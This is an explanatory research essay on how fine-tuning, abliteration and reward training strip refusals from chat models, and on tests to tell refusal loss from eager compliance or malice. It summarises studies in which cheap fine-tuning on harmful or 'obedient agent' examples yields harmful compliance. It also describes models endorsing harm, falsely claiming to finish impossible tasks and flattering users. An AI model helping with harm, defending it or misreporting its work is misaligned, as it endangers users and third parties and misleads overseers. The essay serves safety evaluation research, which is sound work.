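# How to tell a fine-tuned language model that has stopped refusing from one disposed to help with harm

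## How do chat models learn to refuse, and how does fine-tuning undo it?

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer people in conversation. Most chat models decline some requests. If a user asks how to make a bomb, the model usually gives a short apology and little else. An answer that declines a request is a refusal, and one that supplies the harmful content is harmful compliance. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new material, can easily remove refusals. A business that fine-tunes a chat model on its own material can unintentionally get a model that answers requests it used to decline, and people who want the refusals gone can get the same result on purpose.

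It is harder to tell what kind of model remains after fine-tuning. It may show only refusal loss, meaning that it no longer declines harmful requests but is otherwise disposed as before. Or it may show eager compliance, meaning that it has acquired a disposition to help with harm as such. It then does the harm fully, endorses it, and either continues after someone tells it to stop or goes beyond what the user asked. Both kinds of model will answer most of the harmful requests that make up the usual safety tests, so those tests may not distinguish them.

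### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build chat models in stages. During pretraining, they train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, which gives it what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a broad base of information. The resulting "base model" is a poor assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains that it might well follow a question with another question, since questions often follow questions in its training text.

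Post-training turns the base model into a chat model that answers users. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-word training on a much smaller set of curated dialogues, in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers, then rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. When the rewards are based on people's preferences between answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

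Safety training uses these same tools. In the simplest form, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. A model trained this way also refuses some harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this to the wording of the training requests. The model learns to react to cues that accompany harmful requests, including some that are innocent in themselves.

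*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older approach, which trained models to either comply in full or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. A small difference in wording can then change the outcome. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, a model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered one completely and flatly refused the other, whose wording was a little more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to $h \cdot s$, where $h$ is the answer's helpfulness score and $s$ is its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however useful it is, while a partial answer, or a refusal that offers alternatives, can still get a fair amount.

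A deployed model usually serves several parties. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. Operators steer the model mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages.

To find out whether safety training has worked, researchers send the model a few hundred harmful requests and score the answers. Reading them all by hand is slow, so the scorer is normally a judge, which is another language model or a trained classifier. A cheaper option is a keyword rule that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as compliance. Either way, the usual summary is the attack success rate:

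$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{answers that count as safety failures}}{\text{harmful requests sent}}$$

### Ten examples were enough

Customers who fine-tune a model supply examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Training then looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the model's weights $\theta$ that minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

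Fine-tuning makes the target answers more probable. The formula has no term for refusals or harm, so any change in the model's refusals is a by-product of making these answers more probable.

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed how large this by-product can be. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (through the company's paid fine-tuning service) and Meta's openly available Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (the model declines or steers away) to 5 (the model does exactly what the user wanted). The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5.

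The experiments used three kinds of training data. The openly harmful examples paired harmful requests with harmful answers, in sets of 10, 50 and 100. The ten obedient-identity examples contained nothing overtly harmful. In some, the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" that puts the user's instructions first, and in the others it carries out harmless tasks under that name. The ordinary instruction data came from public collections of everyday requests and helpful answers, chiefly Alpaca and Dolly.

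| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, mean score | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat, mean score | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.13 → 4.75 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 1.06 → 3.58 | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.13 → 4.82 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 1.06 → 4.54 | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedient-identity examples (longest run) | 1.00 → 4.67 | 0% → 87.3% | 1.02 → 4.15 | 0% → 68.2% |
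| Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting scores differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which stayed the same before and after training.)

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost under $0.20 on OpenAI's service and raised its rate of full compliance with harmful requests from almost zero to nearly 90%. The obedient-identity result is odder, since no training example showed the model doing anything wrong. The test kept the obedient agent's system prompt, so some of the compliance may depend on it, but the prompt can't explain all of it because the original models scored 0% with the same prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary data did much less damage, and it weakened refusals more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other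 categories.

The models kept most of their general ability after fine-tuning. On MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before fine-tuning, 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, 6.62 after the obedient-identity data and 6.68 after Alpaca. The openly harmful data therefore lowered the score least. On a handful of legal tasks, the model trained on 100 harmful examples got worse at yes-or-no questions and somewhat better at questions that required a written answer.

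Qi and colleagues also report that the harmful answers were of high quality. They base this on the scoring, in which a 5 requires an answer to fulfil the request accurately, and on human readers, who found some of the harm realistic and practical. This is decent evidence that the models did more than leave out the refusal. It is weaker evidence of how good the answers were, because a score of 5 doesn't measure how close an answer came to the best the same model could have written.

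The judge agreed reasonably well with human raters on whether an answer was harmful, but less well on how harmful it was. On 400 answers, Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.792 for harmful versus not harmful and 0.539 on the full five-point scale.

### Later work on ordinary data

Newer models have the same weakness, though its size depends heavily on the set-up. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on versions of Alpaca and Dolly that contained no safety-related questions, and compliance with harmful requests rose substantially every time. The size of the rise depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed could move the compliance rate from 0.73 to 0.82. Training a model on its own answers to the same questions did far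 less damage, which suggests that the new content of the answers matters more than the fine-tuning process itself.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Only 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.3% to 63.6%. With LoRA, a lighter method that restricts how the weights can change, the rates after 100 examples were 2.4% and 4.5%, slightly below where they started. But after 5,000 examples, the Llama model's rate reached 44.8% even with LoRA.

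Guo and colleagues argue that a model that has stopped refusing after fine-tuning can still recognise a harmful request, and that fine-tuning only disturbs the last step, where recognition turns into a refusal. In a fine-tuned Llama, the internal signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. When they copied in the final layer's state from the safe version of the model, they restored 96.9% of the original lean towards refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the first word of the answer anyway.

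Their repair experiments are more persuasive. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, ten refusal examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. This looks a lot like refusal loss, but it only shows that refusals can return. A model with eager compliance might relearn to apologise just as fast, and these experiments only repaired models fine-tuned on ordinary data.

### The same move on different data

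Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo refusals, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) offer an explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*. A harmful training example replaces a refusal with a compliant answer. A harmless example does the same if the model happens to refuse it, as safety-trained models sometimes do. Training on it therefore pushes the model from refusing toward answering, and this may carry over to requests it should refuse.

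The loss of refusal carried over strongly to other requests only when two conditions were met. First, the change had to be large, meaning that the model was strongly inclined to refuse the training requests beforehand. Second, the training requests had to lack a shortcut, a superficial feature that the model could learn to disregard while still refusing other requests as before. In one comparison, the original model refused two sets of training requests about equally often (94% and 91%). The attack success rate was 5% after fine-tuning on the set with a shortcut and 69% after fine-tuning on the set without one. These are single runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

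On three small recent models, data that met both conditions raised the judge's mean score on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, to between 2.08 and 2.82 out of 5. Openly harmful data raised it above 4.5. Ordinary data and the obedient-identity data from 2023 had hardly any effect, with scores of 1.00 to 1.13 and 1.00 to 1.26 respectively. These two findings don't fit well with the earlier results. For ordinary data, the most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which gave similarly mild results on Guo's 100 examples. For the obedient identity, newer models may be better at resisting this sort of role-play.

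The behavioural evidence that harmful and harmless data change a model in the same way is fairly good, but the evidence from inside the model is thin. Wang and colleagues compared the weight changes from different training runs, focusing on the weights where training on their data differed most from ordinary fine-tuning. The changes from their data had similarities of 0.13 and 0.23 to those from two harmful-data runs (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for ordinary data, so the resemblance is slight. As a control, they also trained models on the same requests with refusals as the target answers. Those models refused most or all harmless requests too, so the control was uninformative, and the researchers list it as unresolved.

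### One score, unknown models

All three kinds of fine-tuning data in the 2023 study raised the harmfulness rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate reached 91.8% after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations of openly harmful behaviour, and 87.3% after fine-tuning on ten obedient-identity examples, which contained harmless tasks and promises of obedience. On AdvBench, scored with a keyword rule instead of the judge, the obedient-identity model had the slightly higher rate, at 86.9% compared with 85.0%.

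The judge's scale can't separate a model that has stopped refusing from one disposed to help with harm. It gives full compliance the top score, and the scoring rules describe any such answer as "a direct endorsement of the user's intent", whether or not the model expressed approval. A label of complied or refused is even less precise. Fraser and colleagues show two answers to the same hate-speech request, both labelled "fulfilled", though one was essentially harmless and the other highly toxic.

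Refusal rates and harm scores together can show that two fine-tuned models differ without showing why. After training on the data that met both of Wang's conditions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 94% of AdvBench requests without any refusal phrase, but its mean harm score was 2.82, against 4.64 for the same model after openly harmful training. Less competent answers, half-hearted answers or a different disposition would each produce that gap.

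The possible models also vary widely. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress refusal and involves no harmful examples, while fine-tuning on some narrow sets of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment. Either kind of model can have a high attack success rate, so you can't tell them apart by the rate alone.

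## What would each kind of model do differently?

Telling the possible models apart takes predictions about what each kind would do beyond answering harmful requests, and the predictions need three profiles.

A model with refusal loss writes a phishing email when a user asks for one, but still says phishing is wrong if the user then asks. A model with eager compliance also writes the email, but it defends phishing afterwards and may suggest victims the user hadn't thought of. The third kind, a model with malice, tends to harm people, including the user, when nobody asked for harm.

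Malice and eager compliance can occur separately, even though malice can look like a more extreme form of eager compliance. Suppose a user wants help poisoning a neighbour. An eager model gives the best instructions it can. A malicious model might do the same, or it might give instructions that injure the user, who is also a person it can harm. The second case is a conceptual possibility, not an experimental result. In that case, a judge could rate the malicious model's answers as safer because they are less useful for poisoning. An eager model may never harm anyone unasked. It would give an ordinary soup recipe to a user who asked for one, so a test only for unprompted harm would not detect its willingness to help with poisoning.

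Researchers don't always separate the two kinds of model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promotes illegal or unethical actions. Only the first criterion is close to malice, because a model that just goes along with a user's bad idea could also meet the second.

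"Disposition" here means a pattern of behaviour across conditions, whether or not the model has any inner desire. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "propensity" in much the same sense, for a systematic tendency to produce particular behaviours. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a view, held by some philosophers, that having a desire is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways, so a rich enough pattern of behaviour would amount to a desire. The three profiles don't depend on whether that view is right.

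Telling the two kinds of model apart depends on varying the conditions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs sampled under particular conditions could come from more than one disposition, and *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends changing the conditions systematically for this reason. Several hundred harmful requests under one system prompt count as a single condition in this sense.

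### What goes into the harm score

Many safety tests give each answer a harmfulness score $h_i$ between 0 and 1, with 0 for a refusal. The average over $n$ requests then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \;=\; \frac{\text{requests answered}}{n} \times \text{mean } h \text{ of those answers} \;=\; (1-r)\times q$$

Here $r$ is the refusal rate and $q$ is the mean harmfulness of the answers that aren't refusals. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) score answers this way in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, basing $q$ on how specific and convincing the answers are. If the judge records only whether the model refused, every non-refusal counts as 1, so the score is $1-r$.

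The split depends on what counts as a refusal. The labelling rules in *WildGuard* (2024) count an answer as a refusal if it helps with part of a request and declines the rest, but not if it is full of warnings or tries to help and fails. A model that often tries and fails therefore gets a low $q$ rather than a high $r$.

Quite different models can have the same score. A model scores 0.63 if it refuses 10% of requests and averages 0.7 on the rest, if it refuses 30% and averages 0.9, or if it refuses 37% and gives maximally harmful answers to everything else. Reporting $r$ and $q$ separately solves this part of the problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) did so for models after malicious tampering. Qwen3-0.6B-Base and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The small model had a lower average harm score (0.76 against 0.84) mostly because it wrote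 worse answers, though the score alone could suggest that it was safer.

Together, $r$ and $q$ only describe how a model answers harmful requests, so two models can match on both and still differ in other ways. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested a pair that nearly matches. They made one version of Qwen2.5-7B by fine-tuning on harmful answers and another by abliteration. The fine-tuned version complied with 67.3% of harmful requests, and 80.2% of those answers passed a validity check. The abliterated version complied with 68.7%, and 78.3% of those answers passed. The products of the two rates are 0.540 and 0.538. But on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows explicit instructions, the fine-tuned version scored 24.9 and the abliterated one 69.5.

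### Four more quantities and a worked example

Four other measurements could separate models with the same harm score:

- **Unrequested harm:** the share of harmless requests to which the model gives a harmful answer.
- **Compliance with an order to harm:** the share of conversations in which the model does harm because the operator's system prompt orders it, though the user never asked for it.
- **Compliance despite a ban:** the share of harmful requests the model answers although the system prompt forbids it.
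- **Endorsement:** the share of its own harmful answers that the model stands by when someone asks about them afterwards, as opposed to expressing regret or calling them wrong.

In an example with invented numbers, researchers send 200 harmful requests to each of two models. Each model refuses 20 and answers 180, and its answers have a mean harmfulness of 0.7, so both models score $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$.

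| Invented measurements | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, $r$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean harmfulness of answers, $q$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Harm score, $(1-r)\times q$** | **0.63** | **0.63** |
| Unrequested harm | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Compliance with an order to harm | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Compliance despite a ban | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Endorsement | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Model A fits refusal loss and Model B fits eager compliance. The largest practical difference is in their response to the ban. A one-sentence ban in the system prompt cuts Model A's harmful answers from 180 to 20, while Model B still gives 150. The gap in unrequested harm is the weakest evidence, since 2 harmful answers against 8 on 200 harmless requests could be chance. The order to harm doesn't separate the models very well either, because a model that has lost its refusals will probably obey most orders.

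These figures also need a baseline, because Model A fits refusal loss only if the original model had similar rates of unrequested harm and endorsement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compare every fine-tuned model with its starting point. For twelve of their thirteen training sets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with good answers, which separates the effect of the bad answers from the effect of fine-tuning on that subject.

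### Predictions and their rivals

The table gives the behaviour that each profile predicts. The last column names something else that could produce a misleading result.

| Observation | Refusal loss | Eager compliance | Malice | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of harmful answers | Close to the model's quality on harmless tasks, perhaps with leftover warnings | Full effort, perhaps with extra help | Hard to predict, since the model may help users or sabotage them | Low ability |
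| Harm when nobody asks for it | No more than before fine-tuning | Little or none | Frequent, including harm to the user | Mistakes by a less competent model |
| Operator orders harm | Obeys, and does no more than the order requires | Obeys, and may go further | Does harm with or without the order | General obedience |
| Operator forbids harm | Mostly stops | Often continues | Continues, perhaps covertly | Poor instruction-following if it continues, obedience if it stops |
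| Endorsement or regret afterwards | Calls the answer harmful, as the original model would | Stands by the answer | Stands by the answer or denies the harm | Agreement with the questioner, or a habit of style |

Low ability can make a willing model look reluctant. Evaluators can check for this by giving the model harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If it writes ordinary code as poorly as it writes malware, the poor quality of the malware is not evidence of restraint.

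Loss of ability can also look like malice. A model that has become worse at medicine may recommend a dangerous dose by mistake. Domingues and colleagues therefore treat a rise in misalignment as suspect when the model also loses more than five percentage points on general ability tests. Of the eight models they studied, Ministral-3-14B showed the largest average rise in misaligned behaviour and also lost 6.7 points. Some of that rise may therefore be due to incompetence, but probably not all of it, because Gemma-3-4B lost a similar 5.9 points and showed a much smaller rise.

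A model that carries out an operator's harmful order may carry out any order. Kabir and Tiganj found that models trained by reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests also claimed to have completed tasks they had no means of doing. So a test should include orders that are impossible, or harmless but pointless. If a model accepts all of these as readily as the harmful ones, it is showing obedience, which tells you little about whether it prefers harm.

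A test that bans harmful answers needs a similar control. The fine-tuned Qwen model with an IFEval score of 24.9, for example, might ignore the ban because it ignores most instructions. A tester can forbid something innocuous, such as mentioning prices, and see whether the model obeys. If it ignores only the ban on harmful answers, that would be fairly strong evidence of eager compliance. Obeying that ban is weaker evidence against eager compliance, since a model could be eager to help with harm and still defer to operators. Such a model would show its eagerness in other ways, for instance by adding a better target to a user's fraud plan.

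Endorsement is probably the easiest observation to misread. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users' stances on 93% of the items used to test flattery when the prompt was framed as a casual chat with a friend, but on only 5% under a neutral framing. Asking a model in a friendly tone whether it is happy with its answer could produce endorsement in the same way, so the tester should ask in several tones, including a disapproving one. The tone of the answer can also mislead. Souly and colleagues show an answer that opens with gleeful laughter and a promise to do what the user wants, but then contains only the user's question broken into pieces, which helps nobody do harm.

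No single row of the table is decisive, but the rival explanations account for different rows. Poor instruction-following could explain why a model ignores a ban, but not why it also obeys harmless bans, writes competent harmful answers and defends them to a disapproving questioner. A model that does all of this is hard to explain unless it is eager to help with harm.

### Are these really separate kinds?

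One objection is that the profiles only mark points on a continuum. There is decent evidence that harmful behaviour comes in degrees. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found an internal direction in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the model more misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Individual features raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62%, and could nearly restore misaligned models to their original behaviour. If researchers can turn misalignment up and down like this, a sharp border between the kinds of model seems unlikely.

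But a continuum needn't be a single line. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a propensity as a position $\theta$ on a continuous scale. In a one-sided special case of their formula, if one such number governed all harmful behaviour, the chance of harm in situation $i$ would be

$$P_i = \sigma\big(a\,(\theta - b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $b_i$ is the level of the tendency at which harm becomes as likely as not, and $a$ sets how sharply the chance rises around that level. Answering a harmful request would have a low $b_i$, and harming someone unasked would have a high one. Refusal loss, eager compliance and malice would then be successive stretches of one scale.

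If this version of the objection were right, models A and B would have the same $\theta$, because both answer 90% of harmful requests, and all their other rates would have to match as well. If real models differ as A and B do, one number isn't enough to describe them.

The best evidence on this comes from Domingues and colleagues, though they measured other behaviours, such as deception, flattery and discrimination. They compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on eight commonly used questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviours, on a scale where 0 is no change from the original model and 1 is the worst possible result. The single rate did track the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, so a good deal of the difference between models really is a matter of degree.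 The five models with rates of 0.45 to 0.48 also had similar profiles, so the distinctions may matter less among badly misaligned models. Each model came from only one training run, and none of the eight behaviours involves obeying an operator or endorsing an answer. I'd still expect

 several scales to describe fine-tuned models better than one.

If so, the three profiles are regions in a space with several dimensions, and their borders are partly arbitrary. The measurements are still useful. An operator doesn't need to label a model halfway between A and B to know how much a ban would help, because they can measure the model's compliance despite one.

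A model might also behave like Model A in some conversations and like Model B in others. Harmful fine-tuning seems to make models less consistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more varied answers when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that some harmful fine-tunes of one model identified themselves as a misaligned AI system, while others picked the description of an aligned one.

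Averages can't separate a mixture from a model that is always halfway between, but combinations of behaviours can. Take the invented numbers again, and suppose a model behaves like A in half its conversations and like B in the other half. Under a neutral prompt it endorses 45% of its harmful answers, the average of 10% and 80%. Under a ban, most of the harmful answers come from the conversations in which it behaves like B, so endorsement among them rises:

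$$\frac{0.5\times0.75\times0.8 \;+\; 0.5\times0.10\times0.1}{0.5\times0.75 \;+\; 0.5\times0.10} \approx 0.72$$

A model that is uniformly halfway between the two kinds would stay near 45%, provided the ban doesn't change how a model judges its answers. If the rate rises, the distinction between refusal loss and eager compliance still applies, but to individual conversations rather than to the model as a whole.

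## Can equally compliant models differ in everything else?

The two Qwen models that had nearly the same harm score but very different IFEval scores come from a larger comparison. Kabir and Tiganj used three separate methods to make each of two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, comply with harmful requests, then measured what else had changed. A great deal had changed, but it is less clear how much of it bears on disposition.

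### Three routes to nearly the same score

One route was imitation. Kabir and Tiganj fine-tuned the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which made those particular answers more probable.

Another route was reward. Here the model got only the requests and wrote its own answers. A judge then gave each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a reward $R(x,y)$, which was larger the more seriously the answer violated a safety policy. Training maximised the expected reward

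$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$.

Abliteration, the remaining route, optimises nothing of this kind. It only suppresses the internal direction associated with refusing.

The results don't neatly match what the training alone would suggest. You would probably expect the reward-trained models to show eager compliance, because their reward grew with the harm, and the abliterated models to show refusal loss. Imitation could plausibly lead to either.

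GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, and all six altered models came close to 5 on AdvBench and on the harmful requests compiled by Qi and colleagues. But scores near the maximum can hide differences. On another benchmark, the imitation-trained Llama complied with 46% of harmful requests and the reward-trained Llama with 81%. The imitation-trained and abliterated Qwen models are the pair that nearly matched in both compliance and valid answers, so "equally compliant" is accurate for them but somewhat overstated for the Llama models.

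### What the models lost

The table gives the main results. The ability column is the unweighted average of scores on five tests of school science and common sense (ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande).

| Model | Average ability | Still judges harmful requests to be violations? | Harm score when asked directly → after a prompt to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 59.9 | Yes | |
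| Qwen, imitation | 56.5 | Mostly not | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Qwen, reward | 63.1 | About as before | 5.00 → 1.00 |
| Qwen, abliterated | 59.3 | Less than before | Moderate drop |
| Llama, original | 68.8 | Yes | |
| Llama, imitation | 50.6 | Mostly not | 4.9 → 2.5 |
| Llama, reward | 65.6 | About as before | 5.00 → 2.70 |
| Llama, abliterated | 69.2 | About as before | Larger drop than in Qwen |

Imitation lowered scores the most in both families. Llama's score on ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions, fell from 73.9 to 42.4. The reward-trained Qwen scored higher than the original on all five tests, while the reward-trained Llama scored somewhat lower on all five. Abliteration hardly changed either model's scores.

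*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) found a similar pattern in a separate comparison of six models. Fine-tuning that included harmful examples lowered general ability by 13.4% on average, while abliteration lowered it by 2.2%. The fine-tuned models also made things up far more often. The share of long-dialogue summaries with factual errors rose by 41.2 percentage points after fine-tuning and fell by 1.7 after abliteration. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the error rate rose by 8.9 points after fine-tuning and 3.6 after abliteration. The one exception to the pattern was the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which lost more general ability from abliteration (5.4%) than from fine-tuning (2.8%).

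Neither comparison is strong evidence that learning to do harm makes a model worse at everything else. Nearly all of Halloran's training examples were harmless passages for the model to continue, and so much practice at continuing passages could by itself make a chat model worse at following instructions.

Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge a different problem, which is that they didn't match the training settings. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, differed by a factor of 100 between imitation training and reward training. A gap that large could explain much of the difference in what the models lost. The researchers did vary the number of training steps, and the reward-trained models kept their ability as training went on, while the imitation-trained models lost ability as they became more compliant. This makes it less likely that the imitation-trained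 models lost ability only because they trained for too long, but it doesn't rule out the learning rate as the cause.

They also acknowledge that they did not repeat runs with different seeds, so every figure in the table comes from a single training run or edit. Repeating a run can change the outcome considerably. Young (2026) repeated ten refusal-removal runs on two small Qwen models with a second seed in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. The share of harmful requests that the models still refused changed every time, by a median of 9.4 points. The imitation-trained Llama's loss of 18 points of average ability is probably too large to be noise, but differences of two or three points between the other models may well be noise.

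### Recognising harm and doing it anyway

Kabir and Tiganj also asked each model to audit harmful requests instead of answering them. Each model rated how far a request violated policy, how strongly a safety-trained assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance a helpful answer would contain. They took the ratings from the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted labels, so a model couldn't fail just by wording its reply badly.

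The reward-trained models gave much the same ratings as the original models. They would rate a request as a serious violation that an assistant should refuse, then fulfil it when a user sent it directly. The imitation-trained models' ratings collapsed.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify refusal loss by checking whether a model still recognises harm. A model with refusal loss should recognise it, but the models that kept this ability best were the ones that had received more reward for worse violations. Training of this kind may preserve the ability because knowing what a serious violation is helps a model write answers that a judge will score as one.

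A model's failure to recognise harmful requests is also hard to interpret. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones can't favour the harmful ones. If the imitation-trained models can no longer tell the two apart, that would be some evidence against eager compliance, even though their ratings look the most alarming.

A model that has stopped refusing may still recognise harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one internal direction that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks refusing. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing its judgement of harm. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely affected the internal harmfulness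 signal.

This seems to conflict with the collapse that Kabir and Tiganj report, but both results could be right. A model might still carry the harmfulness signal internally but be unable to use it when asked for a rating. The imitation-trained Qwen, which follows instructions poorly, may also just be bad at auditing. Ratings of harmless requests would help settle this. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model that picks labels at random averages 5.5 for both harmful and harmless requests, whereas a model that has come to see harmful requests as acceptable should give both low ratings.

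Reward training can also affect a model's recognition of harm. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to remove Gemma 3 12B's refusals, then asked the model to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. Its mean rating was 5.96, compared with 7.97 for the original model. The altered model still rated the requests as fairly harmful, but the two-point drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward changes a model's behavior and not its judgment. Kabir and Tiganj's result may therefore be specific to their models or their reward.

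There is also reason to expect some moral knowledge to survive almost any method of removing refusals. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the decision to refuse depends on a narrow internal signal of harm and not on the broader representations with which a model judges right and wrong. The causal evidence for this comes from one model. If the finding holds more widely, an intervention can switch off refusals without affecting most of what the model knows about ethics, and a fine-tuned model's ability to discuss ethics sensibly is very weak evidence of what it is disposed to do.

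The audit is also limited by its wording. Its questions are about what a safety-trained assistant should do with a request, so they test knowledge of a policy rather than endorsement of it. A model could in principle rate a request 10 out of 10 for policy violation and still defend its own answer afterwards. Testing endorsement requires separate questions about the model's own answers. Those questions rely on self-report, and the difficulties of self-report are worse in emergently misaligned models.

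### What happens when the model has to reflect first

Kabir and Tiganj's reflection test comes closer to measuring disposition because it is based on what the model does. They resent the AdvBench requests with a prompt telling the model to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, then decide on its final answer accordingly.

The reward-trained Qwen's mean score fell from 5.00, the highest possible, to 1.00, the lowest, so every one of its answers must have scored 1. The reward-trained Llama's mean score fell from 5.00 to 2.70. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reward-trained models keep their awareness of safety, which makes it easy to reactivate, while imitation-trained models have lost it and barely respond.

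Their reading fits Qwen, where the score fell by 4.0 after reward training and by only 0.7 after imitation. It doesn't fit Llama, where the score fell by 2.3 after reward training and by 2.4 after imitation, and the imitation-trained model ended up slightly less harmful. As a rough guide, if every answer scored either 1 or 5, a mean score of $m$ would imply that a share $(m-1)/4$ of the answers were fully harmful. By that estimate, about 43% of the reward-trained Llama's answers were fully harmful, compared with 38% for the imitation-trained Llama and 78% for the imitation-trained Qwen.

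An earlier version of the paper probably explains why the text doesn't match the Llama figures. In that version, the imitation-trained Llama's score went only from 4.83 to 4.78, so the sentence calling the sensitivity of imitation-trained models negligible was correct. The revised version has new figures but keeps the sentence. More importantly, two measurements of nominally the same condition gave 4.78 and 2.5, while the other three scores after reflection changed by about half a point at most between versions. Whatever Kabir and Tiganj changed, the result for the imitation-trained Llama is too unstable to support a general claim about imitation.

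That leaves one family in which the two kinds of training clearly differ, and even there the cause is uncertain. Besides inviting the model to think, the prompt comes close to telling it to refuse unsafe requests, so a large drop may reflect obedience to the prompt and a small one poor instruction-following. That could explain most of the imitation-trained Qwen's 4.1. As with the ban, the test needs a harmless control, such as a prompt telling the model to consider whether the request mentions a place and to answer in French if it does.

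Obedience is also a serious rival explanation for the reward-trained models' behavior, because they accept almost anything. They claimed to have done impossible tasks and made up information about people and things that don't exist, which Kabir and Tiganj call capability-blind compliance. The reward-trained Qwen answered harmful requests, claimed to have finished impossible tasks, and stopped doing harm when the prompt leaned towards refusing. A general habit of going along with the prompt would produce all three behaviors without any attitude to harm.

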